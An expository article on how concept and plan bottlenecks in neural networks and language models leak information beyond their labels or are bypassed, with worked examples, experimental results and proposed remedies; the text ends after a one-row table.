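# Information leakage through concept and plan bottlenecks in language models

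## Concept layers, plan layers and the two ways information gets past them

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of named concepts from its input and then predicts its output from those concepts. Ordinary networks go from input to output through thousands of unnamed internal numbers, so it is hard to see why they gave a particular answer. With a concept bottleneck, a person can see which concepts drove the answer and correct any that are wrong. The idea dates back to face and animal recognition systems of 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Knab, Steinmann and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred papers on it in *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), and over 80% of those papers were about images alone. Researchers began applying the idea to language models fairly recently.

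Since 2021, experiments have repeatedly found that the concept scores in such models carry information beyond what their names describe. Researchers call this leakage. Many models also have a bypass, a second route from input to output that skips the concepts. Either one weakens the reason for building the layer, which is that people can read it and rely on what they read.

### A small example

Suppose a restaurant chain wants a model to decide which online reviews a manager should answer. A manager should answer any review that complains about the food or the service. The input x is the text of the review. A first network, the concept predictor g, turns x into two scores between 0 and 1, one for "complains about the food" and one for "complains about the service". The output predictor f, usually a much simpler function, turns these scores into "answer" or "ignore". The whole model is f(g(x)).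 The letter c stands for the true concept values, which human annotators supply for training, and ĉ stands for the values g predicts. The correct output is y, and the model's output is ŷ. Koh and colleagues used the same structure to grade arthritis from knee x-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

Suppose a review reads "The waiter was wickedly funny and the risotto was perfect," and the word "wickedly" causes g to wrongly give the service complaint a score of 0.8, so that f returns "answer". A manager who sees the scores can set that one to 0, and f then returns "ignore". This is called an intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value by hand and lets the model recompute its output. Koh and colleagues stress that the edit changes a value inside the model, not the concept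 in the world.

A concept is soft if f receives the 0.8 as it is, and hard if the model first rounds it to a yes. Most published models use soft concepts, and in many of them f receives the raw score before the step that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Raw scores have no upper or lower limit, so no exact number means "certainly yes", and even a simple correction involves guessing what number will work as a yes in the rest of the model. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the usual workaround, in which an intervention sets the unit to the 95th percentile of the values it normally takes for a yes, and to the 5th percentile for a no.

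There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise the output error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a weight that the developer picks. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential version. The bird task gave these error rates:

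| Model | What f learns from | Does the output error shape g? | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True labels | No | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts | No | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Predicted concepts | Yes | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | – | 17.5% | – |

Joint training closes most of the gap to the ordinary network while the concept error hardly moves. The gain may come from slightly better concepts, or from information in the scores beyond a yes or no, and these figures cannot separate the two. (On the x-rays there was no gap to close: the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the ordinary one.)

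### Where the layer goes in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A concept layer can go just before this final layer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built one into Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Their version for news text has four concept units, for world news, sport, business and technology, and recomputes all four at every token. Four numbers are too few to pick the next word from a whole vocabulary, so Sun and colleagues added a group of unnamed units beside the concept units, and the final layer uses both groups. A later design, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), exposes learned concept dimensions at several layers of the network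 instead of only near the output.

The other place for a bottleneck is before the writing starts. A planner model takes the request and produces a plan for the coming sentence, paragraph or whole text, and a writer model turns the plan into text. The plan may be written as an outline or a list of points, or encoded as a list of numbers. The planner corresponds to g, the plan to ĉ and the writer to f. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes a similar design for image generation, in which an encoder maps a written description to concepts such as "bright", "indoor" and "table", and a generator makes the picture from those concepts. A single plan is easier to inspect than a layer that changes at every token, but it has to account for much more of the text.

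### What the layer promises

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a concept module that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". In testable form, the promise is that anyone who reads the layer knows everything about the input that drove the output. This requires two conditions. The first is no bypass, meaning that once the plan is fixed, the output no longer depends on the input. The second is the label-only condition, meaning that each variable in the plan carries no information beyond what its label means.

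A company might answer customers' emails with a planner and a writer. The planner produces the same plan, "apology, refund, closing", for polite and rude customers. But the writer also receives the customer's email, and gives rude customers a colder apology. The plan's labels are accurate and carry nothing extra, so only the no-bypass condition fails, because the customer's tone affects the reply through the email instead of the plan.

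In a different set-up, the writer receives only the plan. The planner writes "apology" for polite customers and "regrets" for rude ones, and the writer has learned during training to write a colder letter when the heading is "regrets". To a person checking the plan, the two headings mean the same thing. Here all the information passes through the plan, but the label-only condition fails because the choice of heading also conveys whether the customer was polite.

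Papers also call a bypass a side channel or a residual connection. Koh and colleagues distinguished such designs from concept bottleneck models because nobody can edit one concept in isolation while the input still reaches the output by another path. In the extreme case, a network predicts both the concepts and the output from the same internal state. Its concept predictions can be perfectly accurate, but editing them doesn't change the output. On the bird task, this design had the lowest species error of any that Koh and colleagues tried, 16.2%.

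Most bypasses in practice are partial. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write a model with a partial bypass as f(ĉ, z), where z is the unnamed part, and they hold z fixed when they correct ĉ. If the restaurant model had a z, a manager who cleared a false service complaint would not change any information about the complaint in z.

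Sun and colleagues try to limit the problem in their news model. They train a small classifier to predict the topic from the unnamed units, and train those units to make its predictions fail. Without this extra training, the concept units identified the topic just as accurately, about 94% of the time, but setting them by hand had much less effect on the text. So accurate concepts are not evidence that the output depends on them. The training removes only the four named topics from the unnamed units, so everything else about the text still passes through them.

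The label-only condition is harder to check because the model's architecture doesn't reveal a violation. Training requires each unit to predict its concept but, as Almudévar and colleagues point out, does not require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept. For example, the first digit of a soft score can indicate whether the review complains about the food, while the remaining digits can carry other information about the input.

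A plausible real case is the text classifier that Sun and colleagues also built, which has no unnamed units. It sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative using 248 concepts that ChatGPT proposed separately for each class. An automatic method scores every training review on every concept, and a correction step then sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to one class and the review to the other. So the training target for "overpriced", a concept from the negative class, is zero for every positive review, including those that complain about the price. Sun and colleagues describe this as correcting noisy labels, and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%. But the target for "overpriced" now partly indicates whether the review is negative, which the model is supposed to work out from the concepts.

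One of their own tests fits that reading. When they switched off the "overpriced" unit, 2,726 test reviews flipped from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these as complaining about high prices. The other 564 may contain complaints that this model missed, or the unit may have responded to something besides price.

### Leakage in bits

These ideas can all be measured with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty of a fair coin toss is one bit. Seeing how the coin landed gives you one bit of information about the toss, while hearing tomorrow's weather forecast gives you none. In symbols, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A) is the uncertainty about A and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once you know B. Throughout, a bar means that what follows it is already known, so I(A; B | C) is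 the information B adds about A when you already know C.

With capital letters for the quantities as they vary from case to case, three statements that are easy to confuse come apart:

- No bypass: I(Ŷ; X | Ĉ) = 0. Given the predicted concepts, the input adds nothing about the model's output.
- Label-only: I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ) = 0. Given the true value of concept i, the input adds nothing about its predicted value.
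- Complete concept set: I(Y; X | C) = 0. Given all the true concepts, the input adds nothing about the right answer.

Whether a concept list is complete depends only on the task and the concepts listed, so it is settled before anyone trains a model. Knab and colleagues treat completeness as the assumption behind the whole design. If managers also answer complaints about noise, the restaurant chain's list is incomplete, and the model must either miss those reviews or encode the noise complaints in one of its two scores. An incomplete list is therefore a strong reason for leakage, though a model can also leak with a complete one.

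The label-only condition is also very strict. A score of 0.99 for a blunt complaint and 0.7 for a veiled one already breaks it, although the difference may be nothing worse than honest doubt. Definitions of leakage usually ask something narrower, namely whether the extra information concerns the output or another concept. In Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, the two kinds are:

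- Concept-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The predicted concept carries more information about the output than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), for two different concepts i and j. The predicted concept carries more information about another concept than its own true value does.

The restaurant model can show both at once. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses the same either-or rule as a toy task; the numbers here are only for illustration. Suppose half of all reviews complain about the food and, independently, half complain about the service. Three quarters of reviews then need an answer, so the uncertainty about Y is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true food label reduces this by 0.31 bits, because a review that complains about the food always needs an answer, and any other review needs one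 half the time.

Now suppose g gives a food score of 0.9 to every review that complains about the food, 0.4 to those that complain only about the service, and 0.1 to the rest. Rounding at 0.5 still gives the correct food label for every review. But the unrounded score also determines whether to answer, so it carries the full 0.81 bits about Y, half a bit more than the true food label, and f can ignore the service score. The food score also carries half a bit about whether the review complains about the service, while the true food label carries none.

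Researchers define leakage differently. Parisini and colleagues compare the mutual information between two predicted concepts, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ), with that between the true pair, I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). If the service score is exact, this gives the same half bit. The two versions differ when both scores pick up a third factor, such as the length of the review. The predictions then carry information about each other, though not necessarily any more about each other's true values. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the predicted concepts add about the output once all the true ones are known. For the restaurant model this is zero, because the two true labels already determine Y. The half bit is in the wrong concept's score, but it is still information about a listed concept. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts bypasses as a form of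 leakage. It seems better to keep the terms separate, since a developer can remove a bypass by cutting a connection, but that doesn't stop a score from carrying more information than its name implies.

Rounding would prevent the trick with the food score, since 0.1 and 0.4 both become a no. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, whereas Makonnen and colleagues, citing experiments from 2021, argue that hard concepts still leak, but less. They disagree partly because Parisini and colleagues' definition of "hard" also requires independent training, in which the output error never reaches g. If the output error does shape g, a hard unit can still leak by giving the wrong yes or no when that helps f.

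## How concept scores come to carry more than their labels

Two groups of researchers ran the experiments that established leakage in 2021.

### The right concept from the wrong part of the picture

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the bird photographs and knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. For the birds, they drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given score. The "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, not just the wing. The "leg colour" maps did not highlight the leg under any of the three methods used to draw them. The models had predicted these concepts correctly, and independent and joint training gave the same result.

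The likely explanation is that every photograph of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels. A network that recognises a goldfinch by its general look can therefore predict its leg colour correctly without using the part of the image that shows the leg. The "leg colour" score would then partly reflect the bird's species.

Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models. The results also depend on the data. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports concepts that correspond to the right parts of the image in synthetic pictures and chest x-rays. So the bird maps are evidence that a concept score can be accurate for the wrong reasons, but not that it always is.

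### One concept doing the work of ten

In the x-ray test, which doesn't depend on saliency maps, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the layer, covering each concept in turn. They compared each model with one that predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. If the layer is a real bottleneck, the two should do about equally well. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade (root mean square error, so lower is better).

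| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept predicted the grade nearly as well as ten. In the clearest case, the tenth concept, predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, while predicting it from the joint model's score gave 0.44. Most of the score's information about the grade therefore came from elsewhere in the x-ray.

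Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training for the leakage. They described the sequential and independent models as performing about as well as the true values. But the sequential models beat the true values on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and the results varied by less than 0.01 between runs. The concept scores therefore carried extra information even when the output had no influence on the concept predictor g.

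### Odd or even

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this using concepts that were deliberately absent from the data. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They then trained g to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the correct answer was "no" on every image. With g fixed, they trained the output predictor f to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even.

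The true labels are useless here because they are the same for every image, so f should get 50% right. It got 69%.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". Instead of training a second network, they took a majority vote among the three training images with the most similar scores. This was right 67.3% of the time with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded ones. They also ran a version with all ten digits left in, where the concept labels determine the answer for two digits and leave a 50% chance of guessing right for the other eight. The labels alone should therefore give about 60% accuracy. Rounded scores gave 59.6% and soft scores 64.2%.

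### Distance from the boundary

A concept predictor divides inputs into a "yes" side and a "no" side. In the simplest case, it computes a raw score s = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant. The score is zero on the boundary between the two sides, and its magnitude grows in proportion to the distance from that boundary. The last step converts s into a soft score between 0 and 1, using a reversible function that preserves the order of the inputs. The soft score therefore encodes both which side the input is on and how far it is from the boundary.

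One distance gives the input's position along one direction, and distances from two different boundaries locate it in a plane. If the raw scores are s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂, then half their sum is x₁ and half their difference is x₂, so f can recover the whole input. It can then learn the task from the input's location, whatever the concepts are called. A deep network first transforms the input into an internal representation, but its last step usually works this way.

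Lockhart and colleagues give an example with a single concept. Four clusters of points lie at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the concept is whether a point is in the upper half. The correct outputs for the clusters, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Knowing which half a point is in doesn't help predict its output, because each half contains one cluster with output 0 and one with output 1. But the soft score varies with height, and predictions from it were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for predictions from the rounded score.

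In the odd-or-even test, the relevant direction was the one along which the images differ most. An image's position along this direction predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy by itself. The position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score, so these scores gave f an approximate measure of it.

The same thing can happen with two inputs that both count as a "yes". Suppose a restaurant chain's model has the single concept "complains about the service" and predicts whether the customer wants a refund. In this example, g counts the angry phrases in a review, n, and computes a raw score of 1.05n − 1.25. A review with two angry phrases gets a raw score of 0.85, which becomes a soft score of 0.70. A review with four gets 2.95, which becomes 0.95. Both reviews complain about the service, so they have the same true label.

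Now suppose that half of all complaining customers want a refund, and that these customers write four angry phrases while the others write two. The label "yes" doesn't help f predict which of them want a refund, but f can tell from the soft score by checking whether it is above 0.8. Among complaining reviews, the score therefore carries one bit of information about the refund, even though nobody trained g to detect refund requests.

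The scores in this example could be correct probabilities. Perhaps 70% of reviews with two angry phrases complain about the service, and 95% of those with four. A score can be a correct probability and still give f other information, so checking whether the probabilities are correct won't detect leakage. For the same reason, Makonnen and colleagues' claim that leakage rules out reading a predicted value as the probability that the concept is present seems too strong.

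Another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments shows how misleading the resulting accuracy can be. They made up a dataset with two input features and three concepts, exactly one of which was true of each example. The true concept labels predicted the output 74.5% of the time. The predicted concepts were wrong in 13% of cases, yet the raw scores behind them predicted the output 95.9% of the time, close to the 99.3% that a network achieved directly from the features. Squeezing the scores between 0 and 1, which doesn't change what the concepts mean, lowered their accuracy to 89.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn that a predicted score for "increased tremors" may be good at predicting Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not.

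### What joint training adds

In sequential training, leakage is a by-product of how the inputs are distributed. Joint training also rewards g for shifting its scores to help f. The refund example shows how small the penalty for this can be.

Training usually measures error as −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose g starts by giving 0.95 to every complaining review. The concept error is then 0.05 per review, and f can only guess about refunds, so the output error is 0.69. If g lowers its score to 0.70 for customers who don't want a refund, the average concept error rises by 0.15 and the output error can fall almost to zero. If training minimizes the output error plus λ times the concept error, this change reduces the total whenever λ is below about 4.5. Lowering the score only to 0.94 gives f the same information, provided f responds strongly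 enough to the small difference, and reduces the total for any λ up to about 130. For comparison, Margeloiu and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

None of these changes turns a "yes" into a "no", so the measured concept accuracy stays the same. The x-ray figures suggest how much leakage the reward can add. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with true values, 0.75 with sequential training and 0.44 with joint training. Joint training caused most of the leakage, but some remained with sequential training.

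### Remedies that fell short

Mahinpei and colleagues first tested sequential training as a remedy, and the odd-or-even result is their evidence against it. They also tried adding unnamed units to the model, in the hope that these would hold any information missing from the concept list and the named units would encode only their own concepts.

For this test, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and computed seven input features from them. The output was "yes" if at least two of the three numbers were positive. The concepts were "x is positive", "y is positive" and "z is positive". All the models used joint training. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

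A model with only the x and y concepts reached 0.999, although the true labels for x and y allow at most 0.875. Each of its two scores also predicted whether z was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit lowered this only to about 0.69. The spare unit was not trained to represent z, and its AUC for z averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs. Inter-concept leakage occurred even when the list included all three concepts, with each score predicting the other two concepts at an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67.

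Mahinpei and colleagues then tried concept whitening, a method from 2020 that makes the units in a layer uncorrelated and aligns chosen units with named concepts. Their model had to classify digits from 1 to 6 by whether they were less than 4. It had units for "is a 1" and "is a 2" but none for "is a 3". They picked a run that passed all three of the method's own purity checks, but a small network given any one unit's output could still predict all three concepts with over 95% accuracy.

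The purity checks can miss leakage for two reasons. First, each unit in an image network produces a grid of numbers, which the checks reduce to a single number, while the rest of the model can use the full grid. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If t is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then t and t² have a correlation of zero, although t completely determines t². The leakage also distorted the weights used to explain the model's answers. The final layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" only 0.056, although the two matter equally for the answer.

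They did see leakage as a useful warning sign. If soft scores predict the output much better than yes-or-no labels do, the concept list probably needs work. In their example, customers buy small apples and acidic grapefruit. The concepts "is an apple" and "is a grapefruit" don't help predict sales, because about half of each fruit sells, but "is a small apple" and "is an acidic grapefruit" predict sales perfectly.

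### Why many concepts make it worse

Each additional score gives f another distance, so longer concept lists locate the input more precisely. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. The task was again to predict whether a digit was odd or even, this time from images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. Each concept was whether a randomly weighted sum of the 784 pixels fell below a random threshold. One such concept gave 55.8% accuracy with yes-or-no labels and 59.2% with soft scores. A hundred gave 78.3% and 92.4%, and a network that received the pixels themselves reached 99%. So even yes-or-no labels leaked more information than one would expect, though less than soft scores.

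These concepts are probably more relevant than they sound. All the weights were positive, so each concept roughly measures the amount of ink, and people use less ink for a 1 or a 7 than for a 0 or a 6. This may explain why the yes-or-no labels did so well, but it doesn't explain the gap between hard and soft scores, which grew from 3 points to 14.

The problem is more serious in image models built on CLIP, a network that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the phrase fits the picture. A developer can use any phrase as a concept, and its score for a picture is the similarity between the two embeddings. Geometrically, each phrase is a direction and the score is the picture's position along it. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared bird attributes written by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model,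 with phrases made of one to five random English words. Models using 512 random phrases identified the species as well as models using 512 GPT-3 attributes, but they did far worse when both were limited to 64.

Wang and Paschke (2026) state the general rule as a proposition in *Concept Flow Models*. It assumes that the classes are linearly separable in the embeddings, meaning that weighted sums of the embedding's numbers can tell them apart without error. It also assumes that the concepts are random directions drawn independently from a sphere, and that f receives unrounded scores. Under these assumptions, once the number of concepts reaches some constant multiple of d, the width of the embedding, the classes are very likely to remain linearly separable in the concept scores, regardless of what the concepts mean.

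Wang and Paschke argue for this informally, but Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) had already proved a closely related quantitative result in *VLG-CBM*. Suppose the best classifier without concepts computes a weighted sum w·z of the embedding z, which has d numbers. With k random concepts, f can use only weightings that combine the k concept directions. On average, these directions capture a share k/d of the squared length of w, so a share 1 − k/d is missing. The expected squared error is therefore at most v(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where v is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. This bound is half of v‖w‖² when k = d/2 and zero when k = d, where f can copy the original classifier exactly. The proof assumes that both stages are linear, that the concept weights come from a normal distribution, and that the embeddings vary in every direction.

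In practice, the effect appears well before k reaches d. Wang and Paschke used random dictionary phrases as concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with embeddings of width 512. A linear classifier without concepts reached 94.6% accuracy. The last column of the table shows results for their own design, which arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts.

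| Random phrases | Ordinary concept layer | Tree of concept layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

One test on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, gave the model a thousand concepts, about twice the width of its embedding. Accuracy was 72.8% with random phrases, 72.9% with concepts that a language model had written for the task, and 73.0% with no concepts. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts in such a model mean anything. Meaningful concepts do help when the list is shorter than the embedding and the classes are hard to tell apart. With 400 concepts for the 200 bird species, accuracy was 65.1% with meaningful concepts and 52.2% with random ones. Because meaningless concepts can also give high accuracy, Srivastava and colleagues compare models at a small fixed number of concepts per class, such as five.

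The tree makes leakage harder because random phrases must separate the classes again at every branching point. A tree with m branching points needs about m times as many random phrases as a single layer, according to Wang and Paschke's proposition. With 60 meaningful concepts, the tree did as well as a single layer on CIFAR-10 (91.6% against 90.9%), but with 60 random phrases it reached only 76.5% against 89.2%. When Wang and Paschke gave a tree with four branching points four times as many random phrases, it matched the single layer. The tree also doesn't guarantee that the concepts fit the picture. For a photograph of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, one of the most active concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean".

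These results about random concepts depend heavily on linearity. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so training can make the concept layer between them irrelevant. Their linear models classified a hundred kinds of object with over 85% accuracy using either random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts. When they added a simple non-linear step to the concept predictor, accuracy with irrelevant concepts fell by about 25 percentage points. The non-linear step makes the choice of concepts matter again, but it doesn't stop leakage, since the network in the original odd-or-even test was also non-linear. The number of concepts also remains a concern for language models with very long concept lists, such as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has about 33,000 named concepts.

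## The case for removing leakage

Suppose an employer uses a concept model to rate job applications, and one of its concepts is whether the applicant plays a sport. The concept predictor g gives 0.95 to men who play a sport and 0.75 to women who do. The output predictor f has learned to add points only when the score is above 0.9. The layer shows "sports: yes" for all of these applicants, but only the men get the points. A recruiter who reads the layer for one of the men will conclude that playing a sport helped him, when it helped only because he is a man. Even if the recruiter saw the exact scores, they would probably interpret 0.95 and 0.75 as degrees of confidence.

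Cases like this motivate the view that a concept layer explains a decision only if each unit holds its concept and nothing else. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate it with photographs of celebrities, where a model could identify men by hiding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". (They leave open whether developers should avoid leakage at all costs.)

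Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give a more innocent example in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. An animal classifier has the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If g scores fur slightly above tail for cats, and tail slightly above fur for dogs, f can distinguish the animals by comparing the two scores. Someone who sees a high score for "fur" then can't know whether it reflects fur or encodes "cat" without studying how this particular g behaves, which a concept layer should make unnecessary.

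### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar and colleagues state the argument in statistical terms. A unit is sufficient for its concept if it keeps all the information about that concept, which makes I(Ĉᵢ; Cᵢ) as large as possible. It is minimal if it also keeps nothing else about the input, so that I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ) = 0, which is the label-only condition. Ordinary training rewards a unit only for being sufficient.

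Their remedy is to add a third term to the training objective:

total = output error + β × concept error + γ × Σᵢ D(p(ĉᵢ | x) ‖ q(ĉᵢ | cᵢ))

Here p(ĉᵢ | x) is the distribution of the unit's value given the input, and q(ĉᵢ | cᵢ) is the distribution expected from the true label alone. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. If the input changes the unit in ways the label can't account for, the two differ and the penalty grows. The developer chooses the weights β and γ.

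For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the true label is yes and −3 if it is no, and the penalty is half the squared distance between the unit's value and the target. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit. The two targets are six standard deviations apart, so the noise almost never turns a yes into a no, but it masks small differences between inputs with the same label.

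In the earlier refund example, f could read a full bit from the difference between scores of 0.95 and 0.94, which are 2.94 and 2.75 before squeezing. With the noise added, that difference carries less than 0.01 bits. Corrections also become easier to define, because a yes is always +3 and doesn't have to be guessed from percentiles.

### Testing the penalty

Almudévar and colleagues tried this on five sets of images, each time leaving some known attributes off the concept list. In pictures of a robot arm holding an object, for example, the task was to name the object's shape, and the list omitted its horizontal position. They trained one small network to predict the omitted attributes from the true concepts alone, and another to predict them from the true concepts and the units. "Leakage" in the table is the share of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes that the units remove beyond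 what the concepts remove. "Strict" is the highest γ they tried.

| Images | Concept accuracy, ordinary | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Output accuracy, ordinary | Output accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 100% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes in a room | 100% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Animals | 98.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |
| Birds | 96.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
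| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

They also omitted two attributes that did not affect the output: the robot object's vertical position and the orientation in the room pictures. Ordinary concept units still removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the first and 20.6% about the second, so these layers keep extra information even when it doesn't help with the task. With the penalty, both figures fell to zero at every γ.

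The penalty removed all of the leakage on the two artificial image sets. On the three photograph sets, the drop in leakage was not much larger than the stated margins of error. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard for highly varied images, and suggest that it depends on the capacity of the underlying network. Low concept accuracy may be another reason. In the table, the lower the concept accuracy, the smaller the share of leakage the penalty removed, from all of it at 100% accuracy to about a twentieth at 84.8%.

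This is expected with a squared distance. If the target for similar inputs is sometimes +3 and sometimes −3, the distance is smallest at the weighted average. In the earlier reviews, a complaint was 70% likely with two angry phrases and 95% likely with four, so the penalty pulls the first group towards 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 and the second towards 2.7. At those values, f can still get about 0.3 bits about refunds despite the noise. The penalty therefore removes arbitrary codes but keeps real uncertainty about whether there is a complaint.

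The leakage figures can also understate how much information still leaks. With the lowest γ, measured leakage on the room pictures fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still named the shape correctly every time. The listed concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, judging by the models that pass on only hard concepts. The units must therefore still have encoded the shape itself. The test missed this because it looked only for omitted attributes, and the shape is the output. Only the stricter settings removed the shape information.

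Under the strict setting, concept accuracy fell by at most half a point, while output accuracy fell on every dataset. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop in output accuracy shouldn't count against the model. If the concepts are about as accurate as before, the lost output accuracy must have come from information outside the concept list.

### Independent training and rounding

An older remedy, independent training with hard concepts, needs no penalty. Margeloiu and colleagues recommended it, as Makonnen and colleagues recount. Because f isn't trained on g's scores, it can't learn that a 0.94 means something different from a 0.95, which fits the one-concept x-ray results. If the model passes on soft scores, though, they still contain the extra information and a different score can still change the output, whereas rounding removes such small differences.

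The drawback is that the two parts "cannot communicate" during training, as Makonnen and colleagues put it, so g can't adapt to f, and f can't learn to allow for g's typical mistakes.

Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concepts, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep it by rounding concept predictions made with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off. Where the concepts had nothing to do with the output, accuracy stayed near 50%, as it should. Accuracy was higher than with plain rounding on two datasets they designed to reward good estimates of uncertainty, but no different on the odd-or-even digits. The rounded predictions will still vary more across repeats for an input near the boundary between yes and no than for one far away, so some information about distance from the boundary probably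 survives.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), like the work of Parisini and colleagues, treats hard models as free of leakage by definition, but in practice the outputs of these models often still reflect some of g's uncertainty. Havasi and colleagues' version draws 200 sets of yes-or-no concept values according to g's probabilities instead of rounding them, runs f on each set and averages the results. Suppose f gives a refund probability of 0.5 when the review is a complaint and 0 when it isn't. A review with a 95% chance of being a complaint then gets a refund probability of 0.475, and one with a 70% chance gets 0.35. The output differs with g's probability, but f can't treat the two probabilities as a code because it only receives a yes or a no.

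### Predicting concepts one after another

One reason hard models were less accurate than soft ones, according to Havasi and colleagues, is that g normally predicts each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, never both, and g gives each a probability of 50%. Separate draws will produce an animal with both or neither half the time, and f wasn't trained on any such animals. Unlike soft models, hard ones can't learn to compensate for this.

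Their solution is an autoregressive predictor, which samples the concepts in order and conditions each one on those before it. Concept k has the probability p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁). Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. When a person corrects one concept, the method reweights its 200 samples so that the correction affects earlier concepts as well as later ones.

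They tested it on the birds and on records of 17,289 hospital patients. The hospital task was to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Its 22 concepts include "severe fever" and "mild hypotension". Both concept lists were complete. In the table, a model's concept predictions for a case count as correct only if all of them are correct, so the figures are much lower than ordinary concept accuracy.

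| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
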